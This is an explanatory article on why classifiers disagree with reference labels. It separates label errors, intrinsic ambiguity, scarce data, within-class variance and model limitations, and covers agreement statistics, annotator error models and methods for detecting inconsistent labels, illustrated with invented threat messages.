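# Why classifiers misclassify: telling label noise from ambiguity, scarce data and model error

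## Misclassification and its possible causes

A classifier is a program that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "letter", "memo" or "invoice" for a scanned page. Developers usually build one by supervised learning. They collect items, have people label them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels. Then they score it on labelled items they kept out of training. A large language model can also classify items without special training, using category definitions in its prompt. In both cases, scoring means comparing each output with the item's label and counting the matches.

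That comparison is made against a *reference label*, and a *misclassification* is a prediction that differs from it. The difference shows only that two judgements about one item disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) lists three explanations that the comparison cannot distinguish: the model is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow several defensible readings. When the label is wrong, a correct prediction can be counted as an error. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in tests of whether a program can pick the intended meaning of a word, where a few wrong labels now determine which of two leading models ranks higher. Scores also depend on who or what produced the labels. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a test built on pictures of discarded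 data-centre hardware, the same five classifiers averaged 71.0% against labels made by a model and 64.4% against labels made by people.

### An invented example

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 messages into "threat" and "not a threat", and its prediction differs from the human label on 100 of them, an error rate of 10%. The following invented messages are each among the 100 for a different reason.

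An annotator clicked the wrong button and gave "I'm going to burn your shop down on Friday" the reference label "not a threat". The classifier's output, "threat", is right, and the mismatch is due to a *label error*.

"You'll regret this" could come from a stalker, or from a friend who dislikes a planned tattoo. Ten careful annotators who have only the text might split six to four. This is *intrinsic ambiguity*, where the available information supports more than one label.

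"I will put antifreeze in your horse's water" is plainly a threat, but the classifier labels it "not a threat". The training set contains thousands of messages about harming people and only two about harming animals. A few dozen more messages about harming animals would probably correct the prediction, so this is a case of *data scarcity*.

A classifier marks "We'll slaughter your lot on Saturday, 4–0 at least" as a threat, though it is harmless football talk. The training set has many harmless messages, but they range over recipes, invoices, song lyrics and match reports, and the violent-sounding ones about sport are closer to real threats than to most other harmless messages. The cause is *within-class variance*, the degree to which members of one class differ from each other. It overlaps with data scarcity, because a fixed number of examples covers a broader class more thinly.

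Some misclassifications are caused by a *model limitation*, which more correctly labelled examples cannot fix. For example, the annotators rightly labelled "He wants to hurt you and I want to help" as "not a threat", because it is a warning. "I want to hurt you and he wants to help" is a threat, but it contains the same words. A classifier that counts words and ignores their order must therefore give both sentences the same answer, however many examples of each it trains on.

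### Notation

A few symbols keep these cases apart:

- $x$ is the item, here a message.
- $y$ is the observed label, which serves as the reference label.
- $y^*$ is the correct label, the one that a correct application of the category definitions gives, where there is exactly one.
- $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's prediction.
- $p(c \mid x)$ is the share of competent annotators who would give $x$ the label $c$.

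A misclassification is $\hat{y} \neq y$, and a label error is $y \neq y^*$. A *model error* is a wrong prediction on a correctly labelled item, $\hat{y} \neq y^* = y$, and can be caused by data scarcity, within-class variance or model limitation. If an item has a correct label and there are only two categories, a misclassification means that exactly one of the annotator and the classifier is wrong, but both can be wrong if there are three or more categories. The annotator and classifier may also have made the same mistake on some of the 900 messages where they agree, and counting disagreements will not reveal those mistakes.

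For "You'll regret this" there is no $y^*$, only a distribution: $p(\text{threat} \mid x) = 0.6$ if the ten annotators are typical. The true value may also be unknown or contested, as Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out. They add that an auditor can sometimes spot a label error without knowing $y^*$: "strawberry" is wrong for a photograph of a tree, whatever the species. (Statisticians write the observed label as a true value plus an error, an approach that Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt to human labelling.)

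### Irreducible error and the excess above it

Some misclassifications would remain however good the classifier. If a single annotator, picked at random, supplies the reference label for "You'll regret this", a classifier that answers "threat" will differ from it four times in ten, and one that answers "not a threat" six times in ten. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, write the error rate of a classifier $h$ as the probability that its output and the label differ,

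$$\mathrm{Err}(h) = P(h(x) \neq y),$$

and the lowest value that any classifier could reach as $\mathrm{Err}^*$. This floor is the *irreducible error*, or Bayes error. If it were 3% in the invented example, an ideal classifier would still differ from the labels on about 30 of the 1,000 messages, though not necessarily on 30 of these 100.

The floor depends on both the inputs and the labels. If each message includes the sender's name and history, "You'll regret this" may stop being ambiguous. Random misclicks by labellers raise the floor because nobody can predict them from the text. A consistent labelling mistake need not raise it, since a classifier can learn the mistake and score well by repeating it.

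What lies above the floor is the excess error, and it has two parts. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the family of classifiers that a given method can produce, for instance all those that work by counting words, and let $\mathrm{Err}_{\mathcal{H}}$ be the lowest error rate within that family. Then, as *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) sets out,

$$\mathrm{Err}(h) - \mathrm{Err}^* = \underbrace{\mathrm{Err}(h) - \mathrm{Err}_{\mathcal{H}}}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Err}_{\mathcal{H}} - \mathrm{Err}^*}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

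Estimation error comes from having only a finite sample to choose a classifier with, as in the antifreeze message. Approximation error comes from the limits of the family of classifiers being considered, as in the word-counting failure. A richer family usually lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, because choosing well from it takes more data. All of these quantities are averages over a whole population of items, so even if we knew them exactly, we could not use them to determine the cause of each error among the 100 messages.

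### Embeddings and nearest neighbours

To decide whether data scarcity affects a particular message, an analyst has to know whether the training set contains anything similar. The usual tool is an *embedding*, a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from an item so that similar items get similar lists. The numbers are like map coordinates, but with many more than two dimensions. In *Class-Wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty and Detect Label Mistakes*, for example, Marks, Griffin and Corso (2024) pass each image through an existing general-purpose network such as CLIP and work with the resulting numbers instead of the image.

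An item's *nearest neighbours* are the $k$ labelled items closest to it, where the analyst chooses $k$. Suppose the five nearest neighbours of "I'm going to burn your shop down on Friday" are all arson threats labelled "threat", but the item itself has a different label. That label then looks suspicious. Neighbour disagreement is the share of neighbours whose label differs from the item's own. The comparison can work even when the network has trained on bad labels, because an item's position depends mostly on its content. *Improving classifier decision boundaries using nearest neighbors* (2023) scrambled part of the training labels and found that consulting neighbours improved accuracy more as the scrambling increased. The paper takes this to mean that wrongly labelled items still end up near items of their correct class.

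How useful an example's neighbours are depends on what the embedding treats as similar. An embedding that ignored word order would put "He wants to hurt you and I want to help" at the same point as "I want to hurt you and he wants to help", so the neighbours would not show how either sentence should be labelled.

### Ho and Basu's three sources of difficulty

Tin Kam Ho and Mitra Basu's *Complexity Measures of Supervised Classification Problems* (2002) was an early attempt to explain why some classification problems are harder than others. It traced the difficulty to ambiguous classes, complex class boundaries, and small samples. Ho's *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* (2003) discusses these three causes with examples.

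Classes are ambiguous when no algorithm could separate some of the cases using the given features. The ambiguity may come from how the classes are defined. In many fonts, for example, the letter "l" and the numeral "1" have the same shape, and only context can distinguish them. It may also come from features that lack the necessary information. Measurements of a shell's shape may reveal its species but not the time of day someone picked it up. A class boundary is complex when it takes a long description to draw, and in the worst case the shortest description is a list of every point with its label. Small samples leave parts of the feature space so empty that a classifier's answers there are largely arbitrary.

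Ho also warns that the last two causes interact. A class made of many isolated subgroups needs far more examples than a compact one. If the sample misses most of the subgroups, the problem can look simpler than it is. A sparse sample can also make a simple problem look complex.

Much of the vocabulary above comes from this scheme, but the scheme takes the labels as given and leaves out inconsistent labelling. This omission matters because the geometry of the data alone cannot distinguish label noise from a complex boundary. Ho's extreme case of a complex boundary is a set of points with randomly assigned labels, which is also what a very badly labelled data set looks like. Marks and colleagues found the same overlap when they added wrong labels to 19 image collections and their measure of each collection's difficulty rose.

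### Why the cause matters

Each cause calls for its own remedy, and a remedy meant for another cause can waste money or do harm.

| Cause | Remedy | What does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Label error | Relabel the item | Tuning the model until it matches the label |
| Intrinsic ambiguity | Accept several labels, or add context | Insisting on a single right answer |
| Data scarcity | Collect more examples like the item | Relabelling it |
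| Within-class variance | Collect examples across all forms of the class, or split the class | More examples of its common forms |
| Model limitation | Change the model or its inputs | More data of the same sort |

A related problem, the *guideline defect*, needs a different remedy. If the written definition of "threat" does not specify whether legal action counts, "I'll see you in court" has no determinate label until someone rewrites the definition. Tai and Li (2026) note in *When F1 Is Not Enough* that changing the model in such a case may still raise agreement with the existing labels without fixing the measurement problem.

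Some items cannot be relabelled. When Philippov and colleagues corrected their test set, they changed 211 labels based on expert reviews and removed another 56 items as unanswerable. In *DRAGON* (2026), a study of sorting software repositories by topic, rare labels had low recall, meaning that the classifier missed many of the repositories that carried them. This seems to be a problem of scarce data, and more examples might help. But between 14% and 16.4% of the apparent errors became acceptable answers once close synonyms counted as matches, and more data would not address those. Harvey and colleagues cite a case in which managers of annotation projects treated every item with low agreement as the annotators' mistake and refused to pay many of the annotators, although so much disagreement more likely meant that the instructions or items were unclear.

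### When causes coincide

The 100 messages often have more than one cause each, so the shares may not add up to 100%. For example, competent annotators may disagree about an unusual message that also resembles nothing in the training set. One cause can also produce another. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber et al., 2023) shows that label errors in the training data generally bias a model's predictions, even when the errors are random, and that a larger sample does not remove the bias. A wrong prediction on a clear, correctly labelled message may therefore result from wrong labels on other messages.

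Calculating the share of errors due to each cause requires a rule for errors with more than one cause, and the rule can matter as much as the data. Suppose reviewers find 40 label errors among the 100 invented messages. Of the other 60, 35 are ambiguous and 45 have too few similar training examples, so 20 are both. Ambiguity's share is 35% if it takes precedence, 15% if scarcity does, and 25% if the joint cases are split evenly. Reporting the joint cases as a separate category is probably the most honest choice, though the result is the hardest to quote. Tai and Li set mixed cases aside when they look for definitions to repair.

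Auditors of real datasets face the same choice, sometimes without saying so. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a well-known collection of scanned documents, reports that about 10.5% of labels are wrong overall and 31.26% in the category "letter". The auditors relabelled 3,878 letters, 3,253 of them as memos, though their own criteria describe the line between letter and memo as frequently unclear. A reviewer with a slightly more permissive rule would count many of those label errors as ambiguity.

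*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examines 1,892 validation images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that all of 66 classifiers got wrong. It counts a label as correct if its class appears anywhere among the objects that later annotators marked in the picture, so a photograph of a desk may keep the label "mouse" even if the keyboard is larger. By that rule, 61% of the images with a clear verdict had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole validation set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and a stricter rule could count these as ambiguous. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything present. The 61% figure stays between 60% and 63% if the images without a clear verdict are all counted as correctly labelled or all as mislabelled, but it rises to 69% if the same images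 are judged by an older relabelling.

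## Annotation inconsistency

An *annotation inconsistency* exists when the same item has different labels, or when two items alike in every relevant respect do. If one annotator labels "I'm going to burn your shop down on Friday" a threat and another labels it "not a threat", one of them has made a label error, and an auditor can know this before working out which label is wrong. If the text or the definitions allow both answers, the inconsistency may not involve an error.

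Annotators can also all make the same mistake. Suppose the guidelines require a threat to have a target, and every annotator takes this to mean a target named in the message. They will all wrongly label "I'm going to burn the place down tonight" as "not a threat". A classifier that correctly answers "threat" is then counted as wrong on every such message, and comparing the annotators with each other won't reveal the cause.

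Klaus Krippendorff, a theorist of content analysis (the systematic coding of texts by people), distinguished three kinds of reliability, which *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) summarises. Labels are stable if the same annotator gives them again later, reproducible if other annotators give them too, and accurate if they match a given standard. Labels must be stable to be reliably reproducible or accurate, but even perfectly stable and reproducible labels can be inaccurate.

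Whether a mistake looks like inconsistency can depend on which annotators are compared. *Uncovering Misattributed Suicide Causes through Annotation Inconsistency Detection in Death Investigation Notes* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined a US register in which staff in each state read investigators' notes and record the circumstances of a death. Classifiers flagged 159 of Ohio's 1,077 labels for "family relationship crisis" as suspicious. Two reviewers trained on the coding manual found that 89 of the 159 were wrong, and 87 of those 89 recorded no crisis where there had been one. Careless errors would probably have gone in both directions, so a shared habit of under-recording seems likelier, although the flagging method may have been better at catching missed crises. Such a habit would look consistent within Ohio and become visible only when the state's labels were compared with those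 of other states.

### Agreement corrected for chance

The usual way to measure inconsistency is to give the same items to two people and count how often they agree. Suppose a second annotator labels all 1,000 invented messages. Each annotator marks 200 as threats, and 160 of these are the same messages:

| | Second annotator: threat | Second annotator: not a threat |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: threat** | 160 | 40 |
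| **First annotator: not a threat** | 40 | 760 |

They agree on 920 messages, so the observed agreement is $p_o = 0.92$. That sounds impressive, but two people who each marked a random fifth of the messages as threats, without reading any, would also agree quite often. The agreement expected by chance is

$$p_e = 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.68.$$

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the annotators have closed:

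$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.75.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Now suppose threats are rarer, and each annotator marks only 50 messages as threats, with 10 in common. They still disagree on 80 messages and agree on 92%, but chance agreement is now 90.5% and kappa drops to about 0.16. The drop makes sense if the threats are what matter, because the annotators agreed on just 10 of the 90 messages that at least one of them called a threat.

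The same effect occurs in real data. *A Framework for Deductive Semantic Content Analysis at Scale in Science Education* (Mjaaland, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic and human coding of students' survey answers, about nine in ten of which belonged to one category. With one embedding model, the automatic codes scored 0.95 on F1, a common accuracy measure that does not correct for chance, but 0.77 on kappa.

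Kappa doesn't measure whether labels are correct. If both annotators misread the rule about targets in the same way, kappa is 1. It also doesn't show why annotators disagree. The 80 disagreements above could come from one annotator's carelessness or from a persistent dispute about what counts as a threat, and kappa would be 0.75 either way. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to single agreement scores for this reason in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*.

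Breaking the agreement score down by pairs of annotators helps a little, because it can show whether one person differs from the others. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes a project in which exact agreement on whether a text was stigmatising fell to 0.39 in the round when a new annotator joined, compared with 0.66 over all rounds. The newcomer's chance-corrected agreement with the two returning annotators was only 0.08 and 0.11, so the fall came mostly from one person differing from the others. The newcomer was not necessarily wrong, though, because the two returning annotators may have shared a bad habit.

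### Slips, stable differences and drift

Xu and colleagues draw on an old distinction in content analysis between random disagreement, caused by passing inattention or fatigue, and systematic disagreement, caused by things like an ambiguous codebook or an annotator's lasting biases. An annotator's standard can also drift over time. To tell these apart, a project can ask annotators to relabel some items after a delay. Someone who misclicked will probably give a different label, while someone who regards every insult as a threat will give the same one again. If an annotator's idea of a threat has shifted, many of the labels will change, perhaps mostly in one direction.

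Having raters judge the same items twice can show that low agreement does not come from carelessness. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate on five-point scales how similar two responses were. Agreement on similarity of meaning was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. (Alpha is related to kappa and can handle several raters and ordered scales.) Yet individual raters were highly consistent when they later saw the same pair in reverse order. They seem to have applied steady but different standards. The differences were mostly small, with two ratings of meaning falling within one point of each other in 81.5% of comparisons.

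One annotator's labels can also drift systematically over time. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its causal function. Months later, the same expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently in every myth. The two readings followed nearly the same sequence of functions but started one step apart, a pattern that random errors would not produce.

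Annotators can change many of their own labels while agreeing with each other about as much as before. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for techniques of social influence in dialogues. Each labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again from scratch. Many of the labels changed, but agreement between annotators barely rose, from an alpha of 0.319 to 0.327. Some of the change was probably learning. The experts listed an average of 3.27 possible consequences of the influence per text on the second pass, up from 2.28, while the non-experts' average hardly changed. If the experts had learned something, the inconsistency between their early and late labels came from improvement, and averaging the two passes would mix good labels with worse ones.

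Agreement can also fall when annotators label the same item at different times. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 for 901 tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of each other, and a kappa 33 points lower for tweets whose first and last labels were more than a day apart. Drift is only one possible explanation, because the delays were not assigned at random. The longest gaps came in later batches, when the annotators were under academic pressure and may have been less careful. Annotators who entered labels in the same minute may also have been talking to each other, which would raise their agreement.

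### A model of where disagreement comes from

Chew and colleagues turn these distinctions into a statistical model. They write $Y_{ijt}$ for the label that annotator $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$, and break it into a true value and three sources of error:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

- $\mu_j$ is the item's true value, which corresponds to the correct label $y^*$.
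- $\beta_j$ is item difficulty. It affects everyone who labels the item, as the missing context does in "You'll regret this".
- $\rho_i$ is an annotator tendency, which a person carries from item to item. An annotator who marks every insult as a threat has one.
- $\sigma_{ijt}$ is situational noise, such as a misclick or the effect of fatigue, and need not recur on another occasion.

The sum of these quantities determines the probability of a correct label, not the label itself ("threat" or "not a threat"). An S-shaped curve converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. With the usual curve, each component multiplies the *odds* of an error, which are the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error.

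This version assumes one truth per item. For tasks where that is doubtful, Chew and colleagues let each annotator have their own:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}.$$

The added term, $\delta_{ij}$, represents individual interpretation. One annotator might sincerely believe that "Come back here and you're dead" is not a threat, because it leaves the recipient a way out. On this view, a label that expresses the annotator's settled reading is not an error, even if everyone else disagrees. Individual interpretation differs from an annotator tendency because it concerns what the person believes is right for a particular item, not how strict or careful they are in general.

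If every annotator labels every item only once, there is no way to tell from the labels whether an unexpected answer reflects a settled interpretation or a momentary slip. Estimating all the terms therefore requires an unusual dataset, in which several people label the same items and later label them again.

### The test on VariErr

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise makes a second statement true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Four annotators labelled 500 items, giving each item as many labels as they thought fit and explaining each label in one sentence, which produced 1,933 labels with explanations. After a break of at least a month (Chew and colleagues say two months), the same four people saw all the labels and explanations for each item, without names,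 and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. Each person judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, for a total of 7,732 judgements.

In one example, the premise says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and four annotators labelled the statement "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5". Two chose "neutral" because the premise gives no upper limit, one chose "entailment" and one chose "contradiction". In a second round, all four rejected the explanation for "entailment". The annotator who had chosen "contradiction" also rejected their own explanation, but two of the other three accepted it. "Contradiction" is therefore an error if the standard is the annotator's own later view, but an acceptable label if the standard is the majority view of the other annotators.

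Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked annotators to re-judge their own explanations, and counted a label as an error if none of the people who gave it to the item still accepted their explanation. By this rule, 188 of the 500 items had at least one error. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.35 at the start, 0.50 after dropping the labels whose annotators had changed their minds, and 0.69 when keeping only those that a majority of the other annotators accepted. Annotators' slips thus account for part of the original disagreement, but far from all of it. However, annotators saw one another's reasons before re-judging their own, so some may have been persuaded by a new argument rather than noticing a slip.

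Chew and colleagues fitted their model to these data under two definitions of error. In the shared-truth version, the correct label for an item is the one whose explanations received the most approving judgements, and any other label is an error. In the other version, a label is an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected their own explanation for it. The table shows how much the log-odds of an error varied with each source, expressed as a standard deviation.

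| Standard of correctness | Items | Annotators | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared consensus label | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Annotator's own later judgement | 0.05 | 1.19 | not estimated |

When errors are measured against a shared truth, an item one standard deviation harder than average has about 2.1 times the usual odds of an error, while an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone has about 1.35 times. When they are measured against each annotator's own judgement, the item makes almost no difference (a factor of 1.05) and the annotator a large one (3.3). The labels are the same in both cases, so whether bad items or bad annotators cause most of the errors depends on what counts as an error.

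The "trials" are two ways of scoring the same label, not repeated labellings. One checks only whether the label matches the consensus, while the other also considers whether the annotator later accepted the explanation. The 0.22 therefore reflects a difference between scoring rules and cannot show how much fatigue or distraction contributes. The items come from a collection that admitted only those on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and an ordinary dataset with plenty of easy items might well show more variation between items.

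The 1.19 is also hard to interpret because it comes from only four people, who each served as both labeller and judge. A further analysis by Chew and colleagues separates the two roles. Approval of an explanation varied far more with who judged it (a standard deviation of 1.08) than with who wrote it (0.13). Much of the 1.19 may therefore come from how strictly people judge explanations, including their own, rather than how carefully they label. Some pairs of annotators also approved of each other's work more than their general strictness would predict (0.48). Chew and colleagues take this as a sign of real differences in interpretation, but concede that a shared shortcut or shared expertise could produce the same pattern.

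Chew and colleagues found that "ambiguous" items had nine times the odds of an error under a shared truth (odds ratio 9.05). This is partly circular. An item counted as ambiguous if the annotators had, between them, approved more than one label for it. Suppose two of four annotators label "You'll regret this" a threat, the other two label it "not a threat", and everyone later stands by their answer. The item is ambiguous by definition, because both labels are still approved. But the shared-truth analysis accepts only one label as correct, so it counts two of the four labels as errors. Chew and colleagues call the measure descriptive and do not claim that ambiguity causes the errors.

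Text features that did not depend on the annotators' judgements, such as sentence length and the number of words the two statements shared, barely predicted errors. The one exception was a negation in only one of the statements, which raised the odds of an error by about a fifth, but this effect disappeared after controlling for ambiguity.

When errors were judged by the annotator's own later view, ambiguous items had *lower* odds of an error (0.68). Chew and colleagues suggest that people find their own readings of ambiguous items coherent even when others disagree. The same circularity may affect this result, though, because an annotator who stands by an unusual label helps to make the item "ambiguous", and one who drops it makes the item more likely to count as clear.

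### Near-identical items with different labels

Many datasets have only one label per item, so an auditor can't compare labels for the same item. In the register that Wang and colleagues studied, two annotators had checked only 5% of the records. An auditor can still compare labels across items. Two messages with the same wording should have the same label unless something outside the text distinguishes them.

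Dickinson and Meurers (2003), in *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation*, developed this idea for text in which every word has a label for its part of speech, such as noun or preposition. Their corpus consisted of *Wall Street Journal* articles that a program had labelled and people had then corrected. The same word can correctly have different labels in different places, since "can" is a verb in "I can play the piano" and a noun in "a can of beer". But the more of the surrounding text two occurrences of a word share, the less likely it is that different labels are both correct.

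The method looks for *variation n-grams*, strings of $n$ words that occur more than once and contain a word whose label differs between occurrences:

1. List every single word that has more than one label somewhere in the corpus. There were 7,033.
2. Extend each occurrence by one word to the left or right. Keep the longer string if it occurs elsewhere in the corpus and the label still varies.
3. Repeat with the strings that remain, until none can grow any further.

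The search stays manageable because a long string can vary in its annotation only if a shorter string inside it does, so the program checks only long strings that contain a varying shorter one. One string it found was "to ward off a hostile takeover attempt by two European shipping concerns", in which "off" was tagged as a preposition in one occurrence and a particle in another. The longest string it found had 224 words.

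Two rules of thumb then separate errors from legitimate variation. Differing labels are more likely to be errors when the repeated string is long, and less likely when the word is at the edge of the string, because part of its immediate context may differ. For example, "joined" was the first word of a 37-word string and had two different labels, both correct. In one place it followed "has", which made it a participle, and in the other it was a simple past tense.

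Dickinson and Meurers manually checked all 2,495 words with varying labels in strings of six words or more. In 2,436 cases (98%) the variation was an error, and fixing these errors meant changing 4,417 labels. Of the 59 legitimate cases, 57 were at the edge of their string. For comparison, they cite an earlier method by Hans van Halteren that flagged places where an automatic tagger disagreed with the human-corrected labels. That method required 6,326 checks to find 1,296 errors, or about 20%.

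The 98% measures how often a flag was right, not what share of all errors the method found. The method needs repeated text, and it finds only errors that somebody made in one place and avoided in another. If every "off" in the corpus had the same wrong label, the method would flag none of them. Human correction tends to create the variation the method needs, because a person correcting a program's recurring mistake will catch some instances and miss others.

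These cases also show how inconsistent labels affect a classifier's score. The annotators' manual says that hyphenated modifiers such as "stock-index" in "stock-index futures" are adjectives. The corpus labels that word an adjective 41 times and a noun 36 times. A program that correctly answers "adjective" every time will therefore disagree with the labels in 36 of 77 cases. More generally, suppose a group of identical items appears $n_g$ times and its most common label appears $m_g$ times. Any classifier that gives identical items identical answers must then produce at least

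$$\sum_g (n_g - m_g)$$

misclassifications, where the sum runs over all such groups. This is a rare case in which an analyst can say that some of the errors in a score were unavoidable without deciding which labels are right. Sometimes there is no way to decide. In 140 of the 2,436 cases the manual did not settle the matter, as with "Motors" in "General Motors", which had the singular label 35 times and the plural one 51 times.

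Dickinson, in *Error detection and correction in annotated corpora*, extended the method from single words to the structure of whole sentences. Repeated wording could also substitute for relabelling. Pizzorno (2026), in *Correction as Annotation*, describes medieval household inventories from Marseille, whose phrasing is so formulaic that ten grammatical patterns cover 44% of the sentences. An expert corrected a program's labels for the inventories in successive batches, so an auditor could compare the labels given to the same phrase in early and late batches. This would measure only whether the expert labelled consistently over time, and a second expert might still disagree.

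### An audit with embeddings

Most collections of short texts contain few exact repetitions, but they may contain many near-repetitions, which an embedding can find. Mjaaland and colleagues used an embedding to audit 2,899 answers in which physics students explained why repeated measurements vary. Researchers had sorted the answers into "limitations" of the experiment, "physical principles", "statistics" and "other". Two of them coded the same 40 answers to test their agreement and reached a kappa of 0.85, conventionally considered almost perfect. One person then coded the rest. Based on the final codes, a random sample of 40 would contain only about nine answers outside the largest category, so the test provided little evidence of agreement on the smaller ones. It also did not measure whether the remaining coder would stay consistent over thousands of answers.

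Mjaaland and colleagues computed the cosine distance between the embeddings of every pair of answers, about 4.2 million pairs. Cosine distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. They flagged an answer if another answer with a different code lay within a distance of 0.15, which gave 669 answers, or 23%. For example, "Distance between the slit and the screen" had the code for limitations, while "The distance from the slit to the screen" had the code for physical principles.

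The 23% figure overstates the share of wrong codes, because a single miscoded answer causes every correctly coded answer close to it to be flagged. When the original team reviewed the flagged answers, they resolved 531 of the inconsistencies by changing 153 codes, about 5% of the dataset. The other inconsistencies apparently remained, and in some cases the different codes may be right, since a small difference in wording can change the meaning. "I will hurt you" and "I won't hurt you" can be close together in an embedding and still need different labels. A threshold below 0.15 would flag fewer such pairs but miss more errors, while a higher one would also flag answers that merely resemble each other and may rightly have different codes.

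The team's embedding-based classifier agreed better with the human codes after the audit. Across ten variants of the classifier, excluding "other", average kappa ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 on the original codes and from 0.70 to 0.81 on the revised ones. Cleaner codes may well explain part of the gain, but the comparison is not independent. The audit looked for codes that conflicted with similarity as measured by the embedding, and the classifier uses the same measure to sort answers, so revising the codes was likely to raise its score whether or not each revision was correct. Five of the eight authors hold shares in a company that develops embedding-based text-analysis tools.

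## Intrinsic ambiguity

Labels can also conflict because an example is intrinsically ambiguous, even when no annotator has made a mistake. For example, if ten careful annotators labeled "You'll regret this", six might call it a threat and four might not.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) defines $p(c \mid x)$ as the probability that an annotator drawn at random from a given population chooses label $c$ for item $x$, under a given guideline, context and set of labels. Changing any of these four conditions can change the split for the same item. Teachers and police officers might read "You'll regret this" differently. A guideline could count vague warnings as threats, the previous message could reveal that the topic is a tattoo, and a third label, "unclear", might attract most of the votes. A 60/40 split is therefore hard to interpret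 without knowing all four conditions.

### What leaves a label open

Harvey and colleagues separate three situations that look the same in a table of conflicting labels. The item may contain too little information to determine a label (impossibility), the instructions may contain too little (ambiguity), or the label may depend on the annotator's own values and opinions (subjectivity). Their "ambiguity" is therefore a defect in the guidelines. Rewriting the definition fixes that defect, but it can't supply information that the item lacks. Where the label depends on values, a rewritten definition can impose an answer, but only by choosing one group's view.

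A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog is ambiguous only to people who see the blurred version. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) discusses a real case. The makers of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, found images by searching the web for each class name, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and had people remove the wrong ones. For a later version, CIFAR-10H, between 47 and 63 people labelled each shrunken test image from scratch. The error floor calculated from their disagreements is higher than the error rate a classifier has achieved on the original labels, so it can't be the true floor for those labels. The original labels drew on information from before the shrinking, so the later annotators' uncertainty was a poor guide to how predictable those labels were.

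Disagreement over a sarcastic message is harder to classify because different causes can produce the same label counts. Suppose annotators split evenly on whether "Great presentation, Dave. You're a dead man." is a threat. If hearing the tone of voice would settle it, the item lacks information. If the annotators disagree about whether to label the literal words or the writer's intention, the guideline has a gap. If they all recognise a joke but disagree about whether joking about a colleague's death is threatening, the split comes from their values.

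The ambiguity of "I'll be outside your house at eight" could come from how the data was prepared. If the previous message was "Can you give me a lift tomorrow?", the text is harmless, and it became ambiguous only when someone split the conversation into single messages. Choices like this are common in data preparation. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had to decide whether to strip the formatting from websites' terms of service before annotators judged how clear they were. Stripping it made the text easier to read but removed the bold type and font sizes, which also affect clarity. If a classifier sees the whole conversation while the annotators saw one line, it may also be penalised for answers based on more context than theirs.

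Harvey and colleagues suggest letting annotators mark an item as impossible to label, which helps to separate missing information from unclear instructions. They also suggest asking the same people to label items again later, which helps to separate unclear instructions from settled personal views. Such relabelling is rare, though. They cite a count of 56 papers that report it, out of more than 80,000 in a computational linguistics archive. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) proposes a single ambiguity score that accounts for both the spread of the labels and the possibility that an item has no solution, with statistical methods for estimating the score from a limited number of answers.

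### Noise or signal

For a long time, projects usually handled disagreement between annotators by taking the majority label or dropping the disputed items. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that this often throws away information. A single correct label makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?", but much less for "Is this comment toxic?". Plank's term *human label variation* covers plausible differences between labels, whether they come from an ambiguous item, an uncertain annotator, a real difference of opinion, or a question with several right answers. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold.

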